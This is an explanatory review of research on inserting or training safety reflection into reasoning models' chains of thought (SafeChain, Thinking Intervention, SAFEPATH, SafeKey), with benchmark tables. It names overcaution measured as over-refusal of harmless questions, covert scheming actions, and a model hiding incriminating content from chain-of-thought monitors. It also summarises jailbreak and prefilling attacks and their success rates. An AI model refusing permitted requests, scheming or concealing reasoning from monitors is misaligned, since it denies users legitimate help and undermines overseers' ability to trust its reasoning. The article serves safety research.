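# Safety aha moments in reasoning models: adding safety reflection to the chain of thought

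## What a safety aha moment is and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. A safety aha moment is a point in that chain of thought where the model starts to assess whether the request is harmful, often with a short sentence such as "Hmm, this is concerning." Since 2025, researchers have tried to trigger these moments, either by inserting a sentence into the chain of thought while the model runs or by training the model to write one itself. The goal is for the model to refuse harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get help that a model was trained to refuse), and still answer everything else as well as before.

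### Thinking and answer

In mid-2023, OpenAI saw the first results that persuaded the company it could train reasoning models at scale, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Its o1 models followed in 2024. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and the training adjusts it towards those that score well.

A reasoning model's output has two parts. The Chinese company DeepSeek instructs its models to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, and rewards them during training for following this format. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole response as y = y_CoT ⊕ y_ans, a chain of thought followed by an answer. OpenAI hides the chain of thought from users of its o-series models, while DeepSeek-R1 displays it.

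A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt x and all the text so far, P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_t−1), and picks one. This probability doesn't depend on who wrote the earlier tokens. If a developer places a sentence in the chain of thought, the model continues from it as it would from its own, and every later token, including those in the answer, is conditioned on it. Prefilling, which means starting a model's output with text it did not write, relies on this. Attackers use it too, since a harmful opening makes a harmful continuation more likely. How much a sentence in the chain of thought changes the answer has to be measured, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) presents evidence that thinking changes few safety decisions in current open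 models.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "aha moment" entered the field in January 2025 with DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1*. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed the required format. Training raised the score of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. An intermediate version of the model was working on an equation with nested square roots when it stopped, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started the derivation again.

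DeepSeek supported the anecdote with word counts. Three people chose ten reflective words, which became five to seven times as frequent over the training run. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek interpreted this as evidence that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop reflective strategies by itself. However, the company doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, so the late spikes came when the model also had more room to write.

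Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. They also traced part of the growth in response length to a flaw in the training formula. DeepSeek's algorithm divides each response's contribution by its length, so the penalty per token for a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is a tenth of that for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. This pushes the model towards longer wrong answers.

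Reflection appeared at different points in other training runs. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in training, then a steady rise in reflection and backtracking, much as DeepSeek had described. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication in which self-reflection appeared as early as epoch 0, and concludes that reflective behaviour alone cannot define an aha moment.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough test, counting "wait" in the output of 120 models and checkpoints. It followed 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without the word. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced the word far more reliably, in 13 of 14 models whose base lacked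 it. Reinforcement learning could multiply the use of "wait" when the base model already had it. In one released recipe for the open model OLMo-3, the rate rose from about 5 to about 13 per thousand tokens.

This and the examples that Liu and colleagues found in DeepSeek's own base model make it likely that R1-Zero's training amplified a behavior the base model already had. A word that is "nearly absent" at the start of a run still appears occasionally. However, the comparisons by Kou and colleagues are observational, and they link the word to a stage of training, not to particular documents. They also include one exception, a model built on Qwen3-4B that acquired the word during reinforcement learning.

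Safety researchers adopted the term within months. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the moment when a model notices that a request is dangerous, and located that moment in the "key sentence", the first sentence after the model restates the request. Its meaning is somewhat different here. In mathematics, an aha moment sends the model back to check a step, and the value of that check can be judged against the answer key. A safety aha moment leads to a decision about whether to help at all, and people disagree about the right decision for borderline requests.

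### Shorter and longer thinking

Before anyone tried to insert safety reflection, Jiang and colleagues measured how the amount of thinking affects safety. They tested twelve reasoning models on two collections of harmful prompts. StrongREJECT contains 310 requests that violate usage policies. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks that language models wrote using tactics learned from real conversations, of which they used 250. No model did well on both collections. QwQ, from the Chinese company Alibaba, responded safely to 97.1% of the StrongREJECT requests but to 64.0% of the jailbreaks.

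When the DeepSeek-R1 family's thinking and answers were judged separately, safe thinking was followed by a safe answer in about 96% of StrongREJECT cases and 88% of WildJailbreak cases. Unsafe thinking was still followed by a safe answer in 39% and 18% of cases, respectively. These correlations don't establish that safe thinking causes safe answers, since an obviously harmful request may produce both safe thinking and a refusal.

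They then tested three ways of controlling the model's thinking, none of which needs training. ZeroThink prefills an empty chain of thought, so the model has to answer immediately. LessThink prefills a one-line thought that the model can answer without much thinking. MoreThink deletes the end-of-thinking marker each time the model writes it, and can replace it with "Wait", until this has happened ten times or the thinking has reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on StrongREJECT and then on WildJailbreak for versions of R1 with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters.

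| Model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2 / 48.8 | 95.2 / 92.8 | 71.2 / 68.4 | 31.0 / 61.2 |
| R1-7B | 36.4 / 49.6 | 99.7 / 89.2 | 94.2 / 64.0 | 42.2 / 52.0 |
| R1-8B | 46.6 / 48.8 | 99.7 / 96.8 | 98.1 / 70.8 | 61.3 / 52.0 |
| R1-70B | 55.3 / 67.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 94.8 | 86.9 / 73.6 |

Ordinary thinking came last in every row. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong tendency to answer safely, which long reasoning overrides, and that forcing them to think longer gives them a chance to notice what they have written. Much later work builds on the idea that extra thinking helps, because MoreThink adds only the word "Wait", which has no safety content. But MoreThink had only a small effect on jailbreaks. R1-7B gained 2.4 points, or six prompts out of 250.

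The ZeroThink results look impressive but need careful interpretation. Jiang and colleagues judged the thinking and the answer together, so an empty chain of thought removes one of the two places where harmful text can appear, which probably explains some of the gain. The comparison also covers only harmful prompts, so a model that had begun to refuse harmless questions as well would have scored just as highly. ZeroThink also gives up the reasoning for which people use these models.

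For that last reason, Jiang and colleagues also built a training set, SafeChain. They had R1-70B answer harmful and harmless prompts five times each and kept only the prompts with five safe responses. They then used the resulting 40,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. This raised R1-7B's share of safe responses from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 61.2% on WildJailbreak, and left its programming scores intact. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's short answers to the same prompts raised both safety figures above 95% but cut the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.3% to 14.5%. All the test prompts came from fixed collections, so neither the thinking settings nor the training was tested against an attacker who knew about them.

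### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI had already trained its o-series models to think about safety by teaching them the text of its safety rules, as *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes. It started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It put the relevant rules before each prompt, collected chains of thought that cited them, and then removed the rules from the prompts, so that a model fine-tuned on these examples had to recall the rules without seeing them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that could read the rules. In OpenAI's example, o1 decodes a disguised request, writes that the user is trying to trick it, works through the policy and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 beat GPT-4o and rival models both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions. The announcement includes no test against an attacker who knew of the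 method.

Academic researchers took up the method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) places it ahead of SafeChain and of STAR-1, a smaller training set of the same kind. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies a version in which a weaker model learns from examples written by a stronger reasoning model. OpenAI later used the method against deception. In its *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, training o3 on rules against scheming cut the model's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% of cases, though rare but serious failures remained.

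Outsiders can't easily tell whether the newest models still depend on deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, does not mention it by name. The overview credits "new robustness safety training techniques" and reports progress over the previous model on both unsafe requests and needless refusals. OpenAI also found Astra better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there, which is a problem for any defence that monitors the chain of thought for signs of danger.

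### What the numbers count

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with. Harmfulness rate is stricter, counting only responses that a judge model scores 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses because they look dangerous. Lower is better for all three, although many papers report over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts answered, where higher is better.

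Percentages from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues have GPT-4o judge the whole output, including the thinking, whereas Ri and colleagues label only the final answer, by a vote of four guard models (models that label text as safe or unsafe). Judges also differ in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues checked four automatic judges against human labels on 272 responses. A search for stock refusal phrases matched the human labels 70.2% of the time, and the guard model Llama Guard matched them 88.2% of the time.

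A worse trap is to read attack success or harmfulness without over-refusal beside it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Attack success | Harmfulness rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses half of all prompts at random | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Careful | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Careful, with a safety reminder added | 4% | 2% | 12% |

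The model that refuses everything has a perfect score in the first two columns but is useless. The last two rows show a subtler version of the same problem. The reminder cuts attack success by more than half, but the model may be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. We can check this with signal detection theory, which Kou and colleagues apply to the word "wait". A refused harmful prompt counts as a hit and a refused harmless one as a false alarm, and d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a share into a distance on the normal curve. Random refusal gives d′ = 0. The careful model scores 2.93 both with and without the reminder, so the reminder has changed only how readily the model refuses.

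When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned R1-7B on STAR-1, its average harmfulness rate over six tests fell from 51.9% to 25.6%, but its score for answering harmless questions that sound alarming also fell, from 94.4 to 77.2. The second drop happened even though STAR-1 includes 915 harmless requests, nearly half the set, to prevent it.

### The usual test sets and models

Those alarming but harmless questions come from XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts are the usual measure of over-refusal. Studies in this area often take their harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and AdvBench, a 2023 list of bluntly worded harmful instructions. Blunt requests are probably easier for models to refuse, given QwQ's 33-point gap between StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. Ri and colleagues found the standard sets of harmful prompts nearly saturated for the models they studied in 2026, so they assembled 2,500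 harder prompts to make differences visible.

Most methods for safety reflection, however, were developed on weaker models. Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples. The 7-billion and 8-billion versions became the standard test models because they run on modest hardware and show their thinking. They are also easy to improve because they start out less safe. R1 gave safe responses to 84.7% of StrongREJECT requests, while R1-7B did so for 36.4%. Part of the reason may be that DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward model built from 106,000 prompts, while the small models were trained only to imitate examples. Kou and colleagues found that these distilled models also write "wait" three to six times per thousand tokens on mathematics problems, so a method that inserts "Wait" is adding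 a word the models already use often.

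## SAFEPATH: one fixed safety sentence at the start of the thinking

The simplest way to give a model a safety aha moment is to write one into its chain of thought. Wu and colleagues made this a general technique in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (March 2025). Two months later, in *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues reduced it to a fixed eight-token sentence, "Let's think about safety first", and also trained models to write the sentence themselves.

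### Thinking Intervention

Wu and colleagues define a function that runs alongside the model. At each step i, it takes the prompt x and the thinking so far, r_<i, and either lets the model write its next token as usual or returns a revised chain of thought from which the model continues. In practice, they use a monitor that appends a fixed text v to r_<i when the latest tokens match one of a list of trigger strings. The trigger can be the marker that opens the thinking, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait". The method needs no training and adds almost no computation.

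Wu and colleagues also used this technique outside safety. Repeating formatting instructions inside the thinking raised the share of prompts on which R1-32B followed every instruction from 70.4% to 77.1%. For safety, they inserted "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" at the start of the thinking and tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe requests and 200 harmful ones. Without the sentence, the R1 models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Adding it raised their refusal rates by over 40 percentage points. QwQ's rate rose by only about 10 points, perhaps because it was safer to begin with. R1-14B and R1-32B still answered nearly all the safe requests (a drop of under 2 points), but R1-7B had a larger drop.

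With a safety reminder also in the prompt, R1-32B refused about 70% of harmful requests when the safety sentence came at the start of the thinking and about 50% when it came later. It answered about 96% of safe requests with the early sentence and about 98% with the late one. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run. However, d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful requests from safe ones, is about 2.3 for the early sentence and 2.1 for the late one, so most of the difference is in how readily the model refuses.

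The default sentence doesn't mention danger. Wu and colleagues also tried a longer text that ended "So I need to verify the dangerousness of the user's request", which is much closer to a safety aha moment. It raised refusals of harmful requests by about 10 points but cut answers to safe requests by more than 10 points.

People who use closed models generally can't apply the technique, because providers don't let them write into the thinking. Wu and colleagues advise providers to be careful about allowing this, since attackers could use it too. Their safety tests used fixed lists of requests and didn't include an attacker who knew about the inserted text.

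### Two versions of the primer

Jeung and colleagues call their sentence the Safety Primer. In the run-time version, the developer inserts it for every prompt, directly after the marker that opens the thinking, and the model continues from there. This is a form of Thinking Intervention that always uses the same trigger and the same text.

In the trained version, the model learns to write the primer when a prompt is harmful. Each training example consists of a harmful prompt from WildJailbreak, the marker that opens the thinking, and the primer. If the primer's tokens are s_1, …, s_8, the loss for a prompt x is

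L(x) = −Σ log P(s_t | x, s_1, …, s_t−1), summed over t = 1, …, 8.

This loss falls as the primer becomes more likely. The example ends after the primer, so it contains no refusal or safe reasoning for the model to imitate. If the model then refuses, it relies on behavior it learned before this training.

Jeung and colleagues also train the model on mathematics problems with correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and on these it learns the whole solution in the ordinary way. A parameter α sets the share of harmful prompts. For R1-8B they used α = 0.5, with 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems, and trained for 20 steps of four examples each. They trained R1-7B for 100 steps on 400 harmful prompts and no mathematics problems. The exact ratio seems to matter little. On R1-8B, α = 0.1 (eight harmful prompts out of 80) gave most of the safety gain, and results stayed about the same up to α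 = 1.

Training with SAFEPATH took 1.5 minutes for R1-8B and 4.1 minutes for R1-7B. The baseline Direct Refusal, which teaches the model to refuse after one fixed line of thinking, took 435.1 and 509.5 minutes, and the other baseline, SafeChain, took 461.7 and 542.3. Jeung and colleagues ran both baselines for 10,000 steps, which works out to about 3 seconds per step, compared with 2.5 to 4.5 seconds for SAFEPATH. SAFEPATH is therefore faster because it trains for fewer steps, not because its primer is short.

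### Results on harmful prompts

The table shows the two models before and after SAFEPATH training. Lower is better in the first five rows and higher is better in the last four.

| Test | R1-7B before | R1-7B after | R1-8B before | R1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 49.2 | 10.4 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails | 41.4 | 12.7 | 36.2 | 7.7 |
| DAN | 79.0 | 8.3 | 82.7 | 5.7 |
| PAIR | 66.3 | 27.5 | 95.0 | 26.3 |
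| Prefilling | 26.2 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 8.6 |
| MATH500 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 84.0 |
| GPQA | 54.6 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.2 | 48.0 | 43.4 | 42.6 |

BeaverTails is a large collection of harmful questions, of which Jeung and colleagues used 1,000. DAN consists of jailbreaks that people shared in online communities. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites a request based on the target model's replies, here for up to three rounds. The prefilling attack inserts a compliant opening into the target's thinking.

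These improvements are large, and the baselines did much worse against jailbreaks. Across the five attacks Jeung and colleagues tried on R1-8B, SAFEPATH cut average attack success from 52.6% to 8.8%, while SafeChain left it at 52.5%. The perfect score on StrongREJECT needs some caution because they sampled only 60 of its prompts. A model that gave harmful answers 2% of the time would have about a 30% chance of giving none in 60.

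PAIR remained the most successful attack, with 21 of 80 attempts succeeding on R1-8B, and Jeung and colleagues name it as the method's main limitation. PAIR adapts to what the model writes, but its attacker had no information about the primer. Jeung and colleagues tested no attack designed specifically against SAFEPATH. The prefilling attack comes closest only in that it occupies the position where the primer would go. On R1-7B, SAFEPATH reduced that attack's success by under a third, the smallest proportional reduction for any attack tested.

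Jeung and colleagues tested the run-time version on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails but not on the jailbreaks. The next table shows the average harmful score on those two collections and the average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500. It also includes ZeroThink, the empty chain of thought from Jiang and colleagues' experiments, for comparison.

| Model | No intervention | ZeroThink | Primer at run time |
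|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 55.0 / 52.2 | 6.9 / 37.0 | 38.9 / 49.5 |
| R1-7B | 45.3 / 65.3 | 4.3 / 47.3 | 18.5 / 64.7 |
| R1-8B | 36.8 / 62.7 | 4.1 / 57.2 | 15.3 / 62.2 |
| R1-14B | 32.9 / 75.6 | 4.3 / 45.5 | 13.3 / 76.1 |
| R1-32B | 25.9 / 74.9 | 3.0 / 55.2 | 11.8 / 74.1 |

This is a good result for a sentence that is trivial to add. It cut the harmful score by more than half on all but the smallest model, and the model kept its reasoning. Placement mattered here too. Jeung and colleagues tried a similar sentence at the end of the thinking, "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety", and StrongREJECT scores were 30.4 points worse on R1-7B and 18.1 points worse on R1-8B than with the sentence at the start. The resulting R1-7B score was only about four points below the score with no intervention.

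Training worked better than inserting the primer at run time. On BeaverTails, R1-8B scored 20.7 with the primer inserted and 7.7 after training. Insertion guarantees that the primer is always there, so a model that had learned only to open with it could at best have matched the run-time score. Training must also have changed what the model writes after the primer, even though the loss didn't cover that text.

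### The loss in mathematics

Jeung and colleagues say SAFEPATH maintains reasoning performance. That is a fair description of R1-7B's mathematics scores, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 3.6 points. R1-8B's score on MATH500 fell from 90.4 to 84.0, or 32 more wrong answers out of 500. Direct Refusal and SafeChain, the two baselines, both did better than SAFEPATH on this test, with 86.6 and 86.2.

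The claim is based largely on AIME 2024, where SAFEPATH lost 3.3 points and each baseline lost 16.6. But AIME has only 30 problems, so SAFEPATH lost one problem and each baseline lost five. MATH500 is larger, so it gives a steadier estimate. It's also odd that the model trained with mathematics data lost more points in mathematics than R1-7B, which was trained without any and lost 0.4.

The sentence itself is probably part of the cause. When Jeung and colleagues inserted it at run time without any training, R1-8B's MATH500 score dropped even further, to 80.6. The average in the table above does not show this drop because the model's GPQA score rose by eight points. R1-1.5B lost 4.6 points on MATH500, and the other three models lost one point or less.

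In one example from the SAFEPATH paper, the trained model had to convert lire into dollars using the price of a gelato. In its reasoning, it began with the primer, recommended consulting a reliable financial institution, and settled on a rough exchange rate that gave $1,000. It used the prices in the question only in its answer, where it reached the correct $1,250.

The primer's mild wording limits this damage. Jeung and colleagues trained R1-8B with the same settings on two blunter sentences. With "I think it's a harmful request", the BeaverTails score fell to 2.7, but MATH500 fell to 47.6. With "I can't answer this question for safety reasons", the scores were 2.0 and 75.8. They conclude that a softer sentence lets the model keep reasoning, which seems right. The experiment also shows a weakness in the training. For MATH500 to fall that far, the model must have been labelling many of the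 problems harmful, so it had not learned to use the sentence only on harmful prompts. "Let's think about safety first" does less harm than the blunter sentences when the model uses it on a harmless prompt.

### When the primer comes back

After training, R1-8B sometimes wrote the primer several times in one response. Jeung and colleagues counted an average of 0.22 primers per problem on MATH500, 1.71 per prompt on StrongREJECT and more than eight under PAIR. The training examples contained the primer only once, at the start, so the model was not directly trained to repeat it. They interpret the repetition as a safety check that the model repeats when its reasoning drifts towards harmful content.

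The primer appears more often on harmful requests than on mathematics problems. But we can't tell from these counts whether harm or subject matter explains the difference, because the only harmless prompts were mathematics problems, which the training mix had also included as a contrast. A fairer comparison would use harmless questions about weapons, drugs or killing a computer process.

The counts also don't show that the repeated primers help the model resist attacks. A small model trained on one phrase may just get stuck repeating it, and that looks like what happens in Jeung and colleagues' PAIR example. The model repeats whole sentences of general advice about thinking twice, then carries the primer into the answer, where it neither helps nor clearly refuses. An average above eight could also come from a minority of responses that loop many times. The primer returned most often under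 PAIR, which was also the attack that succeeded most often. To find out whether the repetitions matter, one could block every primer after the first and see whether more attacks succeed.

### Harmless questions that sound alarming

Jeung and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, later measured it for the 7B model on XSTest's safe questions. The original R1-7B refused 1.6% of them (4 of 250), and the SAFEPATH version refused 41.2% (103 of 250). STAR-1 refused slightly fewer, at 36.4%.

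The training data are a likely explanation. R1-7B was trained on 400 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, so nothing in its training indicated when to leave out the primer. R1-8B's training did include 40 mathematics problems, but these are nothing like an alarming question with an innocent meaning. The result also fits Ri and colleagues' broader finding that many defences mainly push models towards refusing.

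Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, got a very different result when they retrained SAFEPATH as a baseline for their own method. Their SAFEPATH-trained R1-7B refused none of the safe XSTest questions and kept its reasoning scores, but it was hardly any safer. Its rate of harmful responses went from 63.6% to 64.9% on StrongREJECT and from 53.2% to 52.7% on WildJailbreak. R1-8B improved only from 54.0% to 51.4% on StrongREJECT, and the Qwen3 models also changed little. *ReasoningGuard*, which presents another rival method, also reports weaker results for SAFEPATH than Jeung and colleagues did.

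Researchers have little incentive to tune a competing method well when they use it as a baseline, and Lee and colleagues may have undertrained this one. They trained every method with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With only 400 examples and a low learning rate, the models may not have learned the primer at all. Counting how often the retrained models wrote it would show whether the primer failed to protect them or they never learned it.

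## SafeKey: training the sentence that decides

SAFEPATH fixes the wording of the safety aha moment and places it at the start of the thinking. SafeKey, also from May 2025, leaves the wording to the model. Zhou and colleagues looked for the point where a reasoning model normally commits to helping or refusing, and trained the model to recognize harmful requests by that point.

### The key sentence

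A reasoning model usually opens its thinking by restating the request, for example "Okay, so the user is asking for...". Zhou and colleagues call this restatement U and the key sentence that follows it K. If the model starts on the task in K ("First, I need to think about..."), it usually goes on to help, but if it raises an objection there ("Wait, but isn't that really dangerous?"), it usually reasons about safety and refuses.

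One of the paper's examples is a request for help with card fraud, set in a fictional world. The SafeKey model restates the request, writes "But wait, isn't this related to illegal activity?", cites a safety rule and refuses. A model with ordinary safety fine-tuning restates the request in much the same way but then starts reviewing information about credit cards. In the next sentence it writes that this would be illegal in the real world but that the fictional world may have different rules, and it helps.

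To check how common the pattern is, Zhou and colleagues annotated 30 responses from R1-8B and 30 from a version fine-tuned for safety, all to harmful requests from JBB-Behaviors. All 60 responses began by restating the request. In 26 of the R1-8B responses and all 30 from the fine-tuned model, a key sentence after the restatement indicated whether the full response was safe. R1-8B sometimes discussed safety at the start of a response but still answered the request at the end.

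This is thin evidence that K predicts the outcome. With 30 responses, the true figure for R1-8B could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%. The fine-tuned model also gives a fully harmful response to only 3% of these requests, so someone who always guessed that it would refuse would nearly always be right. A better test would use jailbreaks that succeed about half the time, show people the text only as far as K, and ask them to guess how the response ends.

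### What the model can tell from its own restatement

Zhou and colleagues then looked at jailbreaks that had worked on the fine-tuned model. They extracted the restatement from 148 of its responses and asked a judge to decide from the restatement alone whether the original request was safe. As the judge, the fine-tuned model was correct in 80.4% of cases (119 of 148), and GPT-4o was correct in 59.9%. So when asked, the model could often recognize from its own restatement that a request was unsafe, even though it had complied with the request. Zhou and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning led the model to memorize its training examples without learning to use its own reasoning.

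However, all 148 requests were harmful, so the 80.4% doesn't measure false alarms. A judge that called every request unsafe would have scored 100%. The fine-tuned model had recently trained on a thousand refusals and may be biased toward calling requests unsafe, which might also explain why it beat GPT-4o. Running the same test on restatements of harmless requests would settle this.

The experiment also both hid the jailbreak and asked directly about safety, so the direct question may account for much of the improvement. Asking the same question with the original prompt in view could test this. In the other 29 cases, the model judged its own restatement to be safe, so paying more attention to the restatement would not have helped.

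### The STAR-1 training data

SafeKey builds on STAR-1, a public training set that applies OpenAI's idea of having models reason about written rules. To build it, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as violence and privacy, and the team wrote a policy for each, with an objective and rules for responding. They then gave each request and its policy to DeepSeek-R1, which wrote a chain of thought and an answer.

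GPT-4o then scored each example on whether it was safe, whether it applied only the relevant rules, and whether its reasoning was sound. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. Wang and colleagues removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

Fine-tuning R1-7B on these 1,000 examples raised its average share of safe responses on four test sets from 45.4% to 93.3%. Fine-tuning on SafeChain's 40,000 examples raised it to 70.6%. The strict filter helped, since 1,000 examples with lower scores gave 83.9%. The chains of thought also helped. When Wang and colleagues removed them and trained on the answers alone, the model reached 79.2%.

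The fine-tuned models refused too many harmless questions, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, then had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. This produced 915 usable examples. Adding them to the training data raised the share of XSTest questions answered, averaged over two models, from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 94.0% to 90.3%. SafeKey trains on the combined set of 1,915 examples.

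### The two added objectives

Ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1 uses the language-modeling loss L_LM, which covers every token of the example response and gives the key sentence no special weight. Zhou and colleagues add two losses that focus on the text up to and including K. Both require knowing where U ends in each training example. GPT-4o marked these endpoints, and the researchers corrected the harder cases by hand, where U ran to three sentences or more (under 10% of the data).

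The Dual-Path Safety Head works on hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally at each token. Let X be the request and E the hidden states in the model's last layer. Two small classifiers each estimate whether the request is harmful:

S_1 = H_1(average of E over the tokens of X and U)

S_2 = H_2(average of E over the tokens of U)

Each classifier, or head, is a single linear layer. It multiplies the numbers in the averaged vector by learned weights and combines them into one score, which becomes a probability. With y = 1 for a harmful request and y = 0 for a harmless one, the loss is

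L_DPSH = −Σ β_i [y log S_i + (1 − y) log(1 − S_i)], summed over i = 1, 2, with β_1 = β_2 = 0.5.

The classifier's error passes back into the model, so the model learns to produce hidden states in which harmful and harmless requests are easier to tell apart. A classifier like this usually serves as a probe, which measures a property of a model without changing it. The head that takes only U as input is meant for unfamiliar jailbreaks, where the wording of X may resemble nothing in the training data but the restatement may still describe the task plainly. Zhou and colleagues discard both heads after training, so SafeKey adds no overhead when the model runs.

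Better hidden states don't guarantee that the model uses them when it writes K. Query-Mask Modeling is meant to deal with this. It hides the request behind a mask M, and the model has to produce the key sentence from its restatement alone:

L_QMM = −Σ log P(k_t | M, U, k_1, …, k_t−1), summed over the tokens k_t of K.

The model can't lower this loss by using cues in the request, so it has to learn to predict K from U. The examples include harmless requests, for which the right key sentence starts on the task.

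The total loss is

L_total = L_LM + 0.2 L_DPSH + 0.2 L_QMM.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a harmful request gives S_1 = 0.6 and S_2 = 0.3. Then L_DPSH = −0.5 ln 0.6 − 0.5 ln 0.3 = 0.857. Most of this loss comes from the head that reads only the restatement, which wrongly rates the request as more likely harmless than harmful. Suppose also that the correct key sentence has four tokens, and that the model assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 when the request is hidden. Then L_QMM = −ln(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4.828. Together, the two objectives add 0.2 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 4.828 = 1.137 to the loss. If training raises the heads' estimates to 0.9 and 0.8 and the token probabilities to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the addition falls to 0.339.

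Zhou and colleagues switched on the added losses only after 60% of training, because using them earlier interfered with ordinary language modeling. They trained the 8B and 14B models for five passes through the data and used the added losses in the last two. R1-7B learned more slowly and needed ten passes, so they used the added losses in the last four.

### Results

Each cell in the table gives results for the original R1 model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1, and the SafeKey model, in that order. The first seven rows are harmfulness rates, where lower is better. In the last four rows, higher is better.

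| Test | R1-7B | R1-8B | R1-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 37.4 / 2.9 / 0.3 | 26.5 / 0.6 / 0.0 | 13.7 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 48.0 / 3.0 / 1.0 | 32.0 / 3.0 / 0.0 | 28.0 / 2.0 / 0.0 |
| WildChat | 47.8 / 30.8 / 28.6 | 53.0 / 35.4 / 27.3 | 37.0 / 27.3 / 17.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.0 / 42.0 / 22.4 | 72.8 / 27.6 / 18.0 | 56.4 / 20.8 / 10.8 |
| Multi-turn | 42.0 / 44.8 / 37.8 | 42.7 / 48.3 / 39.9 | 37.1 / 37.1 / 30.8 |
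| Prefilling | 66.1 / 29.8 / 16.5 | 70.2 / 24.0 / 12.4 | 48.8 / 18.2 / 7.4 |
| Average harmfulness | 51.9 / 25.6 / 17.8 | 49.5 / 23.2 / 16.3 | 36.9 / 17.6 / 11.1 |
| XSTest (safe questions) | 94.4 / 77.2 / 70.4 | 96.8 / 82.6 / 78.2 | 97.4 / 87.4 / 83.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.7 / 69.5 / 72.0 | 75.0 / 78.0 / 75.0 | 86.6 / 85.4 / 87.8 |
| MATH500 | 85.6 / 89.2 / 89.2 | 80.2 / 81.8 / 80.0 | 90.0 / 89.8 / 89.8 |
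| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 44.4 / 46.0 / 44.6 | 44.9 / 47.6 / 46.4 | 64.1 / 63.2 / 64.3 |

WildChat contains harmful requests that real people sent to chatbots. STAR-1 alone nearly solves StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors, so SafeKey can show an advantage only on the other four tests. The reduction of 9.6 percentage points in Zhou and colleagues' abstract is the average over those four, and the average over all six is about 7 points.

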